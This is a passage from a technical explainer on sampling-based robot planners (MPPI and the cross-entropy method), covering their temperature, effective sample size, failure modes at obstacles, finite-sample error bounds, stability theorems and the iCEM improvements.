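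As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest-cost plan. As $\lambda$ grows, the weights even out and the new plan approaches the plain average of the candidates. That average is the old plan plus a little leftover noise, so a planner with a very large $\lambda$ hardly responds to the cost.

The divergence cannot exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, at any temperature, because the most a planner can do is put all the weight on one of the four plans. At $\lambda = 0.25$ the divergence is already 93% of this limit, so further cooling changes almost nothing. For $n$ candidates the limit is $\ln n$, which is 6.91 nats for a thousand. The ideal distribution $P^*$ has no such limit when plans are continuous, since it can keep narrowing around the best plan as $\lambda$ falls. A real planner can only choose from its batch, so the sample count limits the optimization pressure that temperature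 can apply.

This ceiling is higher than the best-of-$n$ figure of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for four candidates, because it compares the weights with a random pick from a single batch. The best plan varies from batch to batch, which brings the distribution of winners closer to the proposal. A planner could use intermediate temperatures without averaging by drawing one candidate with probability proportional to its weight, which language-model researchers call soft best-of-$n$.

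The executed plan's divergence from the proposal would be a poor measure for MPPI, because averaging changes it even without selection. The plain average of $n$ independent Gaussian candidates varies much less than any one candidate. For a plan of 350 numbers and a thousand candidates, this reduction in variance alone produces a divergence of 1,034 nats. The divergence of the weights does not include this effect.

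### Effective sample size

Engineers more often monitor the *effective sample size* (ESS):

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals $k$ when $k$ of the $n$ candidates share the weight equally and the others have none, so it is 1 when a single candidate has all the weight and $n$ when all the weights are equal. *Exploration as Feedback in Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) divides it by the number of samples to measure how efficiently the planner uses them.

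The ESS also limits the KL divergence of the weights from equal weights. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that $\ln \mathrm{ESS}$ never exceeds the entropy of the weights, $H = -\sum_i w_i \ln w_i$. The divergence is $\ln n - H$, so it is at most $\ln(n/\mathrm{ESS})$. If a thousand candidates have an ESS of 100, the divergence is at most 2.30 nats.

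When the ESS falls close to 1, the new plan depends on one or two random samples. Williams and colleagues warn that the plan then jumps between solutions from one update to the next. *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (2026) proves that a lower temperature requires more samples. The temperature must therefore be low enough to favour good plans but high enough to average over many samples.

The right temperature $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the costs. In *CoRAL* (2026), a robot-control system, a language model writes the cost function, so nobody knows that scale in advance. The system therefore adjusts $\lambda$ at every planning step to reach a target ESS. The method in *Toward Single-Step MPPI via Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026) learns the temperature during training, along with the distribution it samples candidates from.

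### The plan that nobody scored

MPPI rolls out every candidate plan, but uses their weighted average without rolling it out first. Whether this matters depends on the shape of the cost function. If two plans miss a target by half a metre on opposite sides, their average hits it. More generally, when the cost function is convex (a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph), the average plan has a cost no higher than the weighted average of the candidates' costs.

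This rule fails when there is an obstacle in the way. Suppose an obstacle extends one metre to either side of a vehicle's path. Each plan is a single number, the sideways position at which the vehicle passes, and its cost is the square of that position, plus 100 for a collision. The four candidates are −1.2, −0.4, 0.3 and 1.3 metres. The middle two hit the obstacle and get practically no weight. At $\lambda = 1$ the outer two get 56% and 44%, so the weighted average is −0.11 metres, close to the middle of the obstacle. The outer two plans have costs of 1.44 and 1.69, but the averaged plan has a cost of 100.01.

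The ESS does not reveal the problem, since 1.97 out of four is not low. Lowering the temperature helps in this batch. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the average moves to −1.01 metres and clears the obstacle by one centimetre, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it clears it by 18 centimetres. But this works only because one side has a slightly lower cost. If both sides had the same cost, no positive temperature would favour either one.

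The trouble arises because the projection step minimizes $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^* \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(U, \Sigma))$, which heavily penalizes a Gaussian that gives low probability to either good route, so the best single Gaussian sits between them. Minimizing the divergence in the other direction would favour a Gaussian around one route. Williams and colleagues considered this but rejected it for real-time use, because the problem is no longer convex and requires gradient steps whose size is hard to tune.

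Honda describes several fixes. One planner sorts the candidates into clusters, averages within each cluster and picks the cluster whose average plan has the lowest cost. Other planners minimize the reverse divergence, which takes several rounds of updates per cycle, or replace the single Gaussian with a mixture that can represent both routes. A safeguard that needs less computation is to test the average with one more rollout and fall back on the best candidate if the average scores badly.

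Replanning often solves the problem without any repair. A vehicle far from the obstacle has time for many more planning cycles, and if its plan leans slightly left, more candidates in the next batch pass on the left. Honda connects this with what Kappen called symmetry breaking, in which the two routes stay about equally likely until the vehicle comes close, and then one becomes more likely. The controller therefore commits to a route later than a conventional one would. Honda warns that this delay can become dangerous when obstacles move or time is short.

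### Two confusing names

Papers differ on whether $\lambda$ is a temperature or an inverse temperature. Williams and colleagues call it the "inverse temperature", and *Smooth Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2026) still does. In physics, temperature divides the energy in the exponent. Here $\lambda$ divides the cost, which takes the place of energy, so $\lambda$ is the temperature, as Theodorou and colleagues say. When Williams and colleagues warn against raising the temperature too high, they mean making $\lambda$ too small.

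The same reversal explains why *Predictive Sampling* describes its best-of-$n$ planner as "MPPI with infinite temperature". If the temperature is $1/\lambda$, an infinite temperature means that $\lambda$ is zero, and all the weight goes to the lowest-cost plan. If the temperature is $\lambda$, best-of-$n$ is MPPI at zero temperature, and MPPI at infinite temperature would ignore the cost. Even at $\lambda = 0$, the two planners differ if the MPPI batch contains only noisy copies of the current plan and not the plan itself, because the new plan can then score worse than the old one.

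### MPPI as gradient descent

Gradient descent lowers a function by repeatedly stepping in the direction in which it falls fastest. MPPI computes no derivatives, and the cost may have jumps where no derivative exists. Fazlyab and colleagues show that it nevertheless performs gradient descent on the free energy, treated as a function of the plan $\mu$ at the centre of the proposal:

$$F(\mu) = -\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}_{V \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma)}\!\left[e^{-J(V)/\lambda}\right]$$

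The Gaussian noise blurs the jumps, so $F$ is smooth. Its gradient is $-\lambda \Sigma^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[V] - \mu)$. A *preconditioned* method multiplies the gradient by a chosen matrix before stepping. With the matrix $\Sigma/\lambda$ and a step size $\eta$, the update becomes

$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[V] - \mu\big)$$

A step size of 1 moves the plan all the way to the weighted average, which is the ordinary MPPI update.

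Temperature changes the objective itself. Theodorou and colleagues note that when $\lambda$ is large, the free energy $F$ is close to the mean cost minus the variance of the cost divided by $2\lambda$, and they call this form of objective risk-seeking. For the four plans above at $\lambda = 4$, the approximation gives 1.344, against an exact value of 1.345. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, $F$ approaches the lowest cost among the plans the noise can reach. A hot planner therefore moves towards regions where plans are good on average, and a cold one towards regions that contain at least one very good plan. Favouring a region for its best plan is reasonable if the noise exists only in the search. If the machine itself is noisy, as the derivation by Williams and colleagues assumes, it may not be able to follow that plan. Honda retells Kappen's illustration of a spider that can either cross a pond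 by a narrow bridge or walk around it. The spider should take the bridge if it is sober, but may do better to walk around if it is drunk.

Fazlyab and colleagues also prove when an MPPI step lowers the free energy, assuming exact averages rather than sample estimates. A full step is guaranteed to lower it if the variance of the reweighted distribution $P^*$ always stays below three times that of the proposal in every direction. An obstacle can violate this condition by pushing the weight out to plans on both sides of it.

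They turn the condition into a design rule: the noise variance should be at least $D^2/12$, where $D$ is the largest distance between two allowed plans. For a plan consisting of a single number between −1 and 1, this is the variance of a uniform draw over the range. For a plan with 350 such numbers, the rule requires a standard deviation of 10.8 on each, so practically every candidate would break a limit. The rule is sufficient but not necessary, and it is far too conservative for long plans.

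In a simulated test, a car moving at constant speed had to steer through a cluttered area to a goal. With one update, MPPI had an average cost of 26.14 and a runtime of 16.8 seconds. Five updates lowered the cost to 23.98 but took 34.4 seconds, and ten lowered it to 23.85 but took 47.8. Log-MPPI, a variant that draws candidates from a different distribution, reached 24.3 in 17.1 seconds. Changing the distribution gave most of the improvement of the extra updates with almost no added runtime, although the averages come from only three random seeds.

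### Cooling while the planner searches

A planner that can afford several updates per cycle need not keep one temperature throughout. It can start hot, to explore, and cool down to settle on the best plan. The usual schedule multiplies $\lambda$ by the same factor after every update. Wang and colleagues let the weights set the pace. They divide the entropy by its maximum to get $\hat{H} = H/\ln n$ and update the temperature by

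$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \nu^2\,(1 - \hat{H})\,\lambda$$

where $\nu$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The factor $1 - \hat{H}$ is the KL divergence of the weights divided by its ceiling $\ln n$. For the four plans above it is 0.03 at $\lambda = 4$, 0.32 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.93 at $\lambda = 0.25$. The planner thus cools drastically while the weights are nearly even and slows down as they concentrate. The noise variance shrinks by the same factor as the temperature. A further rule switches to a cautious fixed rate if the entropy falls below a threshold, to stop the search from freezing on a poor plan.

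Wang and colleagues compared this schedule with fixed-rate cooling from the same starting temperature. On 50 random layouts with one to five obstacles, this schedule lowered the average cost from 322.2 to 272.7, and nearly every run succeeded under both schedules. On a course with three obstacles, it cut the median number of updates from 48 to 13 and the average solving time from 3.44 seconds to 0.83, and all 100 runs succeeded under either schedule. The ESS on that course dropped from 91% of the 3,000 samples to fewer than three samples within four updates. This drop did no visible harm, but every method could solve the course.

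The hardest task was to pass through a gap in a narrow corridor. The new schedule succeeded in 22 of 100 runs, compared with 18 when Wang and colleagues removed the entropy threshold and 16 with fixed-rate cooling. Differences this small could easily be chance. On the three-obstacle course, the version without the threshold was slightly faster, at 12 updates and 0.67 seconds. The experiments therefore support adaptive cooling much better than they support the threshold, which is meant to prevent freezing.

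## How sampling error and temperature affect the controlled system

Even with a correct model, an MPPI controller does not find the best plan exactly. Because $\lambda$ is above zero, worse plans keep some weight and pull the average away from the best plan. This error is the *bias*, and drawing more samples does not reduce it. The average also varies from batch to batch because $n$ is finite, and this error is the *noise*. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces the bias but usually increases the noise.

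Suppose a plan is a single number $u$ with cost $(u-2)^2$, and the proposal is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With infinitely many samples, the MPPI weights would put the new plan at $4/(2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the temperature. This is 1.33 at $\lambda = 1$, a bias of 0.67, and 1.90 at $\lambda = 0.1$, a bias of 0.10. Reducing the standard deviation of the sampling noise in the new plan to 0.01 takes about 10,600 samples at $\lambda = 1$ and 5,600 at $\lambda = 0.1$. Lowering the temperature reduces both errors in this example, because the few candidates that still have significant weight lie close together.

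If the plan has nine more numbers, each with its own squared cost and a proposal already centred on its best value, the bias in the first number stays the same. But keeping its noise at 0.01 now takes about 149,000 samples at $\lambda = 1$ and 245 million at $\lambda = 0.1$. A candidate gets a high weight only if all ten numbers are close to their best values, and they must be closer when the temperature is lower.

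The bias in this example is a fixed fraction $\lambda/(2+\lambda)$ of the starting error, so repeating the update shrinks it toward zero. At $\lambda = 1$, the plan's distance from the best value falls from 2 to 0.67 and then to 0.22. Yi and colleagues proved more generally in *CoVO-MPC* (2024) that, for quadratic costs and infinitely many samples, repeated MPPI updates converge to the best plan, with the error shrinking by at least a constant factor each time. Honda notes that this rate depends on the temperature and the proposal's covariance, and that Yi and colleagues derived the covariance that makes convergence fastest.

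### Bounds for more general costs

Lei, Nešić and Pu's *Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* bounds both errors without requiring a quadratic or convex cost. It assumes that the model predicts the machine's behavior exactly, that actions have limits, and that the planner draws its candidates independently within those limits.

The bias bound needs three further conditions. First, changing the plan must change the cost by at most $L$ times the size of the change, which excludes the jump of 100 for a collision in the earlier obstacle example. Second, there must be a single best plan $U^*$, and for any given distance, every plan farther than that from $U^*$ must cost more than $U^*$ by at least some margin. Third, the proposal must have some chance of producing a plan near $U^*$, whatever state the machine is in.

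The proof compares plans near $U^*$ with plans far from it. Take two distances, $r$ and a larger one $R$. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate lands within $r$ of $U^*$, and let $g$ be the least extra cost of any plan further away than $R$. The nearby plans cost at most $Lr$ more than the best, so the distant plans' share of the total weight is at most $e^{-(g-Lr)/\lambda}/p$. If $U_\lambda$ is the plan that infinitely many samples would give, then

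$$\|U_\lambda - U^*\| \;\le\; R + \frac{2\sqrt{d}\,u_{\max}}{p}\, e^{-(g-Lr)/\lambda}$$

where $d$ is the number of numbers in the plan and $u_{\max}$ is the largest size any of them can have. As $\lambda$ falls, the second term vanishes for any $R$ if $r$ is small enough. Since $R$ can be as small as we like, the bias goes to zero.

How low the temperature $\lambda$ must be depends heavily on the proposal. If only one candidate in 59,000 lands near the best plan, as in the earlier example with ten numbers, and $g - Lr$ is 1, the bound guarantees that distant plans have less than 1% of the weight only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.064.

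The noise bound requires only that every plan's cost lies between 0 and some number $C$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the plan $U_{n,\lambda}$ from $n$ samples satisfies

$$\|U_{n,\lambda} - U_\lambda\| \;\le\; 4u_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n\delta}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{C^2}{2\lambda^2}\right)$$

As the temperature $\lambda$ falls, $n$ must grow in proportion to $e^{C^2/\lambda^2}$ to keep this bound constant. Halving the temperature from $C/2$ to $C/4$ raises this factor from $e^4$ to $e^{16}$, which multiplies the required samples by $e^{12}$, or about 160,000.

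Two plans within the action limits are at most $2\sqrt{d}\,u_{\max}$ apart, so the bound is informative only when it is below that distance. With $\delta$ at 5%, getting the bound even that low requires about 4,400 samples at $C/\lambda = 2$ and 710 million at $C/\lambda = 4$.

### Why the noise bound is so pessimistic

Much of this growth comes from a loose bound in the proof. One step replaces the variance of the cost with $C^2$, although a quantity between 0 and $C$ cannot have a variance above $C^2/4$. Using $C^2/4$ instead would reduce the 160,000 to about 20.

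A more direct argument gives an even tighter bound. The noise depends on the mean squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight. Before normalization, each weight $e^{-J/\lambda}$ lies between $e^{-C/\lambda}$ and 1, so its square is no larger than the weight itself. The ratio is therefore at most one over the mean weight, and so at most $e^{C/\lambda}$. By this bound, raising $C/\lambda$ from 2 to 4 multiplies the number of samples needed by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

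Even the improved bound depends on $C$, which has to cover the worst plan the limits allow, even if the proposal almost never draws it. Lei and colleagues also give a sharper bound that uses the variance of the cost under the proposal and under reweighted forms of it. This bound can be much smaller when the candidates have similar costs, but an engineer would have to estimate the variances.

In their simulation of a four-link arm, leaving the arm where it starts has a cost of at least 84, so $C/\lambda$ is at least 840 at the temperature of 0.1 used in the control test. The simple bound would require more than $e^{700{,}000}$ samples, but the test used 5,000.

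### The four-link arm

The arm had to move its tip through a narrow passage between obstacles to a target. Each plan set four joint torques at each of five steps, or 20 numbers in all. Lei and colleagues compared two Gaussian proposals with the same small spread, one centred on the best plan a conventional solver had found offline and the other on zero torque. They used a run with 400,000 samples to approximate the result with infinitely many.

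Across 15 temperatures from 0.00001 to 100, colder planners generally had less bias but more noise, with the noise measured from 20 repetitions of 5,000 samples at each temperature. At $\lambda = 7$, increasing the number of samples from 500 to 50,000 reduced the noise about tenfold, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. Centring the proposal on the best plan gave smaller errors, but a real controller would not have that plan in advance. The coldest results are less certain because even 400,000 samples may leave most of the weight on a few candidates.

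In the control test, the arm replanned for 20 steps in each of 200 runs per proposal. Its tip moved towards the target and then stayed close to it.

### From planning error to practical recurrence

The effect of these errors on the machine depends on how much progress a good plan would make. Let $V(x)$ be the lowest cost of any plan starting from state $x$, and let $s(x)$ be a lower limit on the cost of a single step from there. If the horizon is long enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ each cycle satisfies

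$$V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t) \;\le\; -a\,s(x_t) + b\,\Delta$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants and $\Delta$ is $L$ times the sum of the bias and noise bounds. Far from the goal, $s(x)$ is large, so $V$ falls despite the planning error. Close to the goal, the error can cancel the progress. The guarantee therefore takes the machine to a neighbourhood of the goal, and smaller errors allow a smaller neighbourhood.

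Lei and colleagues call the result *practical recurrence*. It holds for any bounded starting region, any tolerance around the goal and any acceptable probability of failure. If the horizon is long enough, the temperature is low enough, and the number of samples is then large enough for that horizon and temperature, the machine will come within the tolerance in a fixed number of steps, with at most the acceptable probability of failure. The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will stay there, because the planner draws a new batch of samples every cycle and even a rare bad batch may eventually occur.

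The number of samples needed also grows with the number of steps. In the proof, keeping the total risk at 5% over 101 steps means limiting the risk in each cycle to about 0.025%. Since the noise bound requires $n$ to grow as $1/\delta$, this takes about 200 times as many samples as allowing a 5% risk in a single cycle.

The arm test illustrates this theorem but does not meet all its conditions. The theorem requires a positive step cost at every state away from the goal, but the arm's step cost depends on the tip's position, the joint speeds and the torques, and a four-link arm can put its tip on the target with many combinations of joint angles.

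### Stability with disturbances

Honda's survey described closed-loop stability as an open problem for this family of planners. *Finite-Sample Closed-Loop Stability of Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (Yoon and Kim, 2026) addresses it for linear systems with quadratic costs and random disturbances. A formula called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) gives the best action for such systems. Yoon and Kim choose the final penalty so that the best plan's first action equals the LQR action for any horizon, and then treat MPPI as LQR with an added error.

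The bias then has an exact formula. If the plan is a single number $u$ with cost $h(u-u^*)^2$ and the exploration noise has variance $\sigma^2$, one update leaves a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + 2h\sigma^2)$ of the starting error. The bias is zero if the current plan is the best one, $u^*$. Reducing the exploration noise increases this fraction because the planner moves less from its old plan.

Yoon and Kim prove that the machine's expected distance from the goal shrinks by a constant factor until it reaches a floor. Disturbances, planning errors and occasional bad batches of samples all contribute to this floor, and drawing more samples does not remove the part due to temperature. The guarantee holds only for a finite period, because Gaussian disturbances will eventually push the machine out of any bounded region.

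Yoon and Kim tested the result on a simulated object with a position and a velocity, using a ten-step horizon and $\lambda = 1$. Their formula gives 153 samples as sufficient, though it relies on a constant that they calibrated for this system. Without disturbances, the system was unstable with 10 or 20 samples. The decay factor, which is lower when the object settles faster, was 0.995 with 50 samples, 0.939 with 200 and 0.755 with 10,000. For LQR it was 0.362. They also report that 30 samples are enough in practice, which they define as a decay factor below 0.99, but this is hard to reconcile with the factor of 0.995 at 50 samples.

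In 30 simulated runs with disturbances, increasing the number of samples from 50 to 500 also reduced the average final distance from the goal from 1.65 to 0.92. With 500 samples, the system remained stable even though the effective sample size averaged only about 1.5 candidates. A low effective sample size is therefore a poor predictor of instability, at least on a problem this simple.

The nonlinear case requires a stronger assumption. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Stochastic Stability of Nonlinear MPPI via Contraction Theory and Control Lyapunov Functions*, assume that an exact MPC controller would stabilize the machine, bringing any two trajectories closer by a factor $\beta$ at each step. MPPI keeps this stability if the part of its error that grows with distance from the goal takes up at most half of the margin $1-\beta$. The sample threshold has the same form as in the linear case and does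 not depend directly on the size of the disturbances.

Yoon and Kim tested a pendulum with $\beta = 0.936$, so the error could contribute at most 0.032. The average distance from the goal settled between 0.2 and 0.4, while the theorem guaranteed only that it would fall to around 100. The task was also easy, because the goal was for a heavily damped pendulum to hang at rest, which it would eventually do without a controller. With weak damping, the condition failed in some of the configurations they tried, and the theorem gave no guarantee for those.

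### Convergence to the global optimum

Fiedler and Borghi (2026), in *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, study repeated updates on one fixed cost function, without the feedback loop. The function may have jumps and many local minima, as long as it has a single global minimum whose cost is clearly lower than the cost anywhere further away. With infinitely many samples and a low enough temperature, the updates get as close to the global minimum as required from any starting distance. At such a temperature, a plan that starts within 8 units of the minimum reaches an accuracy of 0.1 in at most eight updates.

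One of their examples has a global minimum at 0 and a worse local minimum at 3. Starting from 4 with a noise standard deviation of 0.35, the infinite-sample updates stopped near 3 at all three temperatures tested. With a standard deviation of 1, they moved towards 0.

A colder planner could escape even with the smaller noise, but only by relying on extremely rare samples. If the cost is also well behaved near its minimum, Fiedler and Borghi show that it is enough to have

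$$n \;\ge\; \frac{12K}{\delta}\left(1 + \frac{M\sigma^2}{\lambda}\right)^{d/2} e^{\,r^2/2\sigma^2}$$

for $K$ updates, where $r$ is the starting distance, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in every direction and $M$ limits how sharply the cost curves near its minimum. For a start 4 units away, the last factor is about 3,000 when $\sigma = 1$ and more than $10^{28}$ when $\sigma = 0.35$.

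Here the sample bound grows as a power of $1/\lambda$, much more slowly than the exponential in the bound from Lei and colleagues, but the exponent is half the plan's dimension. Halving the permitted error requires a temperature about four times lower, which multiplies the sample bound by about a million for a plan of 20 numbers.

The theorems also differ in what they assume about the model and the proposal.

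| Result | Model and cost | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Yi and colleagues | Quadratic cost | Infinitely many samples |
| Lei and colleagues | Exact model, no disturbances, bounded cost, one best plan | Independent draws within the action limits, with some chance of landing near the best plan |
| Yoon and Kim, linear | Exact linear model plus Gaussian disturbances, quadratic cost | Gaussian around a current plan that stays within fixed bounds |
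| Yoon and Kim, nonlinear | Exact smooth model plus Gaussian disturbances, one best plan, a stabilizing MPC controller | Gaussian around a current plan that stays within fixed bounds |
| Fiedler and Borghi | One fixed cost function with a single global minimum | Gaussian around the current plan, with fixed covariance |

None of these results covers errors in the model itself or an obstacle with equally good routes on both sides. If one route is only slightly better, there is a single best plan, but the bias bound requires a very low temperature. Making the cost gap between the routes 100 times smaller makes the required temperature at least 100 times lower, and the number of samples needed to control the noise can rise steeply.

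## How repeated elite selection compounds

When plans are long, a single batch of random candidates rarely contains a very good one. The cross-entropy method (CEM) spreads its samples over several rounds and uses the best candidates from each round to choose where to sample next.

1. Start with a Gaussian proposal that has a mean and a standard deviation for every number in the plan.
2. Draw $n$ candidates, roll them out and rank them by cost.
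3. Keep the cheapest fraction $\rho$ as elites.
4. Give the proposal the mean and standard deviation of the elites.
5. Go back to the second step, usually for a fixed number of rounds.

The machine then executes the first action of either the final mean or the best candidate.

The name comes from the fourth step. Walker, Frisch and Hanebeck (2026), in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples*, derive the refit by looking for the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from the elite distribution $P_E$. If the new proposal has density $g$, that divergence is

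$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_E \,\|\, g) = -\mathbb{E}_{P_E}[\ln g] - H(P_E)$$

The entropy $H(P_E)$ does not depend on $g$, so only the first term, the cross-entropy, affects the choice of $g$. If $g$ is Gaussian, the cross-entropy is smallest when $g$ has the mean and covariance of the elites. MPPI fits its Gaussian in the same way, but to cost-weighted candidates instead of equally weighted elites. Because CEM weights its elites equally, it depends only on the order of the costs, as best-of-$n$ does.

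### Rare events

CEM began as a way to estimate small probabilities. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) traces it to a 1997 algorithm by Reuven Rubinstein for rare events in complex networks. If a telephone network rejects one call in a million, an ordinary simulation has to run for a very long time to produce enough rejections for a good estimate. Importance sampling, which MPPI also uses, can draw from a distribution that makes rejections common and correct the estimate with a likelihood ratio, but it needs a suitable distribution. CEM finds one in stages. It refits the distribution to the samples that gave the most extreme tenth of the current outcomes, then raises the threshold and repeats.

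The tutorial's example is a network of five links with random lengths, in which the shortest route between two points is very rarely longer than 2. With 1,000 samples per round and $\rho = 0.1$, the threshold rose from 0.575 in the first round to 1.032, 1.502 and 1.917, and reached 2 in the fifth. A final 100,000 samples from the fitted distribution gave an estimated probability of 1.34 in 100,000, with a relative error of 3%. Ordinary simulation needed 100 million samples for the same precision and took about 2,000 times as long.

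Rubinstein soon realized that the same procedure could solve optimization problems, because a near-optimal solution is a rare event under random sampling. The optimizing version leaves out the likelihood ratio, since it doesn't need to estimate a probability under the original distribution.

### Five rounds in one dimension

Suppose each new batch came from the first proposal, restricted to the region that the previous elites occupied. With an elite fraction of $\rho = 0.1$, the second round would keep the top tenth of the top tenth, and $k$ rounds would keep the top fraction $\rho^k$. That is $k \log_2(1/\rho)$ bits of optimization, or 16.6 bits for five rounds. Five rounds of 1,000 candidates use 5,000 in total, while best-of-$n$ would need about 270,000 to reach the same KL divergence.

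CEM falls short of this in one dimension because it replaces the elites with a Gaussian. For example, if a plan is a single number $u$ with a standard normal proposal and a cost of $-u$, larger values are always better. With many samples, the best tenth lies above 1.28 and has a mean of 1.755 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The elites stop at 1.28 and thin out slowly above it, but the fitted Gaussian is symmetric, and one in eight of its draws falls below 1.28. Plans above 3 make up 1.35% of the elites but only 0.12% of the next batch.

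Because the cost is linear, every round repeats the first on a smaller scale. The mean moves 1.755 current standard deviations and the spread shrinks to 0.41 of its size, so after $k$ rounds

$$\mu_k = 1.755\,\frac{1 - 0.411^k}{1 - 0.411}$$

This approaches 2.98 and never passes it.

| Round | Cutoff with exact selection | Mean with CEM | Standard deviation with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 1.75 | 0.41 |
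| 2 | 2.33 | 2.48 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 3.09 | 2.77 | 0.070 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 2.90 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 4.26 | 2.95 | 0.012 |

The mean can never exceed 2.98, however many rounds the planner runs. About one draw in 700 from the first proposal is better than that, so the limit is 9.4 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. The KL divergence from the first proposal still grows by about 0.89 nats a round, because the distribution keeps narrowing around a plan that has almost stopped improving.

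Picking the best candidate from a single batch would do better here. The best of the first 1,000 candidates averages 3.24, and the best of 5,000 averages about 3.68. A planner that executes the final mean therefore usually gets a worse plan than the best one it sampled in the first round.

Restoring the likelihood ratio would prevent the stall if samples were unlimited. The elite cutoff would be 1.28, 2.28 and 3.03 in the first three rounds and would keep rising, whereas without the correction it is 1.28, 2.28 and 2.69. But with a realistic number of samples, a few distant draws would have enormous weights, because the fitted Gaussian has much thinner tails than the first proposal.

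### Slowing the collapse

The usual fixes make the spread shrink more slowly. If the planner moves the standard deviation only halfway to that of the elites in each round, the mean in this example can travel 5.96 original standard deviations, twice as far as before. To get the full doubling, the mean must still move all the way to the elite mean each round. Smoothing the mean and the standard deviation equally slows both by the same factor, so the mean still stalls at 2.98.

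de Boer and colleagues recommend smoothed updates that give the new fit a weight between 0.4 and 0.9. Their main concern is problems with discrete choices, where an option that happens to be missing from one set of elites gets a probability of zero and can never return.

Another remedy is a noise floor, which is a minimum standard deviation. With a floor of 0.1, the mean in the example moves by 0.18 in every round from the fourth onwards and never stalls, but the floor also limits how precisely the planner can settle on a plan. A floor can also be too low to matter. The CEM planning module in prt-rl, *prt_rl.model_based.planners.cross_entropy*, keeps 10 of 100 candidates in each of five rounds by default. Its default floor when it warm-starts the next search is one millionth, far below the spread of 0.012 left after five rounds in the example. The module also widens the spread by a factor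 of 1.5 at each warm start, which has more effect. Designers can also add noise to the fitted variance. *Improvements on Learning Tetris with Cross-Entropy*, by Thiery and Scherrer, examines the influence of noise when CEM tunes a Tetris player.

Small elite sets make the variance collapse faster. Even for a variable with no effect on the cost, the variance of ten elites around their own mean is on average 10% lower than the variance of the distribution they came from. Over five rounds, that variable would lose about 41% of its variance. If the cost has several local minima, the search can then get stuck near the one that supplied most of the early elites.

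### Why rounds help in many dimensions

With more dimensions, repeated rounds can do far better than a single batch. In another example from de Boer and colleagues, CEM searched for a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, scoring each guess by its number of matching digits. It drew 50 strings per round and kept the best five. The elite cutoff rose from seven matches in the first round to nine in the second and ten in the third, after 150 draws. A single batch of 150 random strings would contain the answer only about 14% of the time.

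CEM succeeds here because it fits each digit separately. One elite may have the first few digits right and another the last few, and the next batch can combine them.

This effect can be large in the linear example. Suppose a plan has ten numbers that contribute equally to the score, and the planner fits a separate standard deviation to each. The first round again raises the mean score by 1.755 standard deviations, but each number contributes only a tenth of the variance, so its standard deviation falls by only 4%. The planner draws the ten numbers independently in the next round, so the standard deviation of the total score also falls by only 4%. With many samples per round, the mean score after five rounds is 8.06 original standard deviations above the start, whereas the cutoff after five rounds of exact selection would be only 4.26. Fewer than one in a quadrillion draws from the first proposal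 would score as high as that mean.

The gain depends on ignoring correlations among the elites, where a low value of one number tends to go with high values of the others. With a full covariance matrix, which captures these correlations, the spread of the total would shrink to 0.41 of its size and the mean would stall at 2.98 again. But ignoring correlations is harmful when actions work only in combination, because mixing two good plans can then produce a bad one. CEM also needs a score that rewards partial progress. If only the complete string earned a point, the plans in the first batch would usually all score zero, and the planner could not rank them.

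### Drawing better candidates

Independent noise at every step is a poor way to generate plans that need sustained movement, because most of the actions cancel. Thirty random one-unit pushes carry an object about 5.5 units, while thirty in the same direction carry it 30. In *Sample-efficient Cross-Entropy Method for Real-time Planning* (2020), Pinneri, Sawant and colleagues therefore use coloured noise, which makes successive actions similar. Its power at frequency $f$ is proportional to $1/f^\beta$, so $\beta = 0$ gives independent actions and larger values give smoother ones. They used $\beta = 0.25$ for a simulated running cheetah, which has to change its actions quickly, and values between 2 and 3.5 for standing up and handling objects.

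Their planner, iCEM, has several other additions:

- It keeps 30% of the elites from one round to the next, and also from one time step to the next.
- It reduces the batch by a factor of 1.25 each round, since a narrower search needs fewer candidates.
- It clips actions at their limits instead of redrawing them, so full-strength actions occur more often.
- It adds the mean to the last batch and executes the first action of the best sequence. Standard CEM executes the mean without rolling it out.

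Pinneri and colleagues tested iCEM on six simulated tasks with an exact model. On the five tasks for which they calculated savings, iCEM needed 2.7 to 21.9 times fewer rollouts to reach 90% of the score that the best older version of CEM achieved with 4,000 rollouts. At budgets of up to 1,000 rollouts per step, its average performance was 1.2 to 10.3 times that of the best older version. The largest ratio came from a door-opening task that gave no reward until the door moved. On that task, a standard CEM planner never succeeded with 100, 300 or 500 rollouts, while iCEM succeeded at least 96% of the time. When the reward also guided the hand towards the handle, both planners always succeeded.

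Stronger selection explains little of this gain. With 100 rollouts, iCEM draws about 40, 32 and 26 new candidates in its three rounds and keeps ten elites each time. Ignoring the reused elites, exact selection at those fractions would provide about 5.0 bits, compared with 4.6 for the standard planner's two rounds of 50 and 5.2 for best-of-100. The experiments also suggest that the gain comes from the proposal distribution. In tests that added or removed one component at a time, coloured noise consistently had a large effect, followed by reusing elites and executing the best sequence. Most of the additions mattered less at larger budgets.

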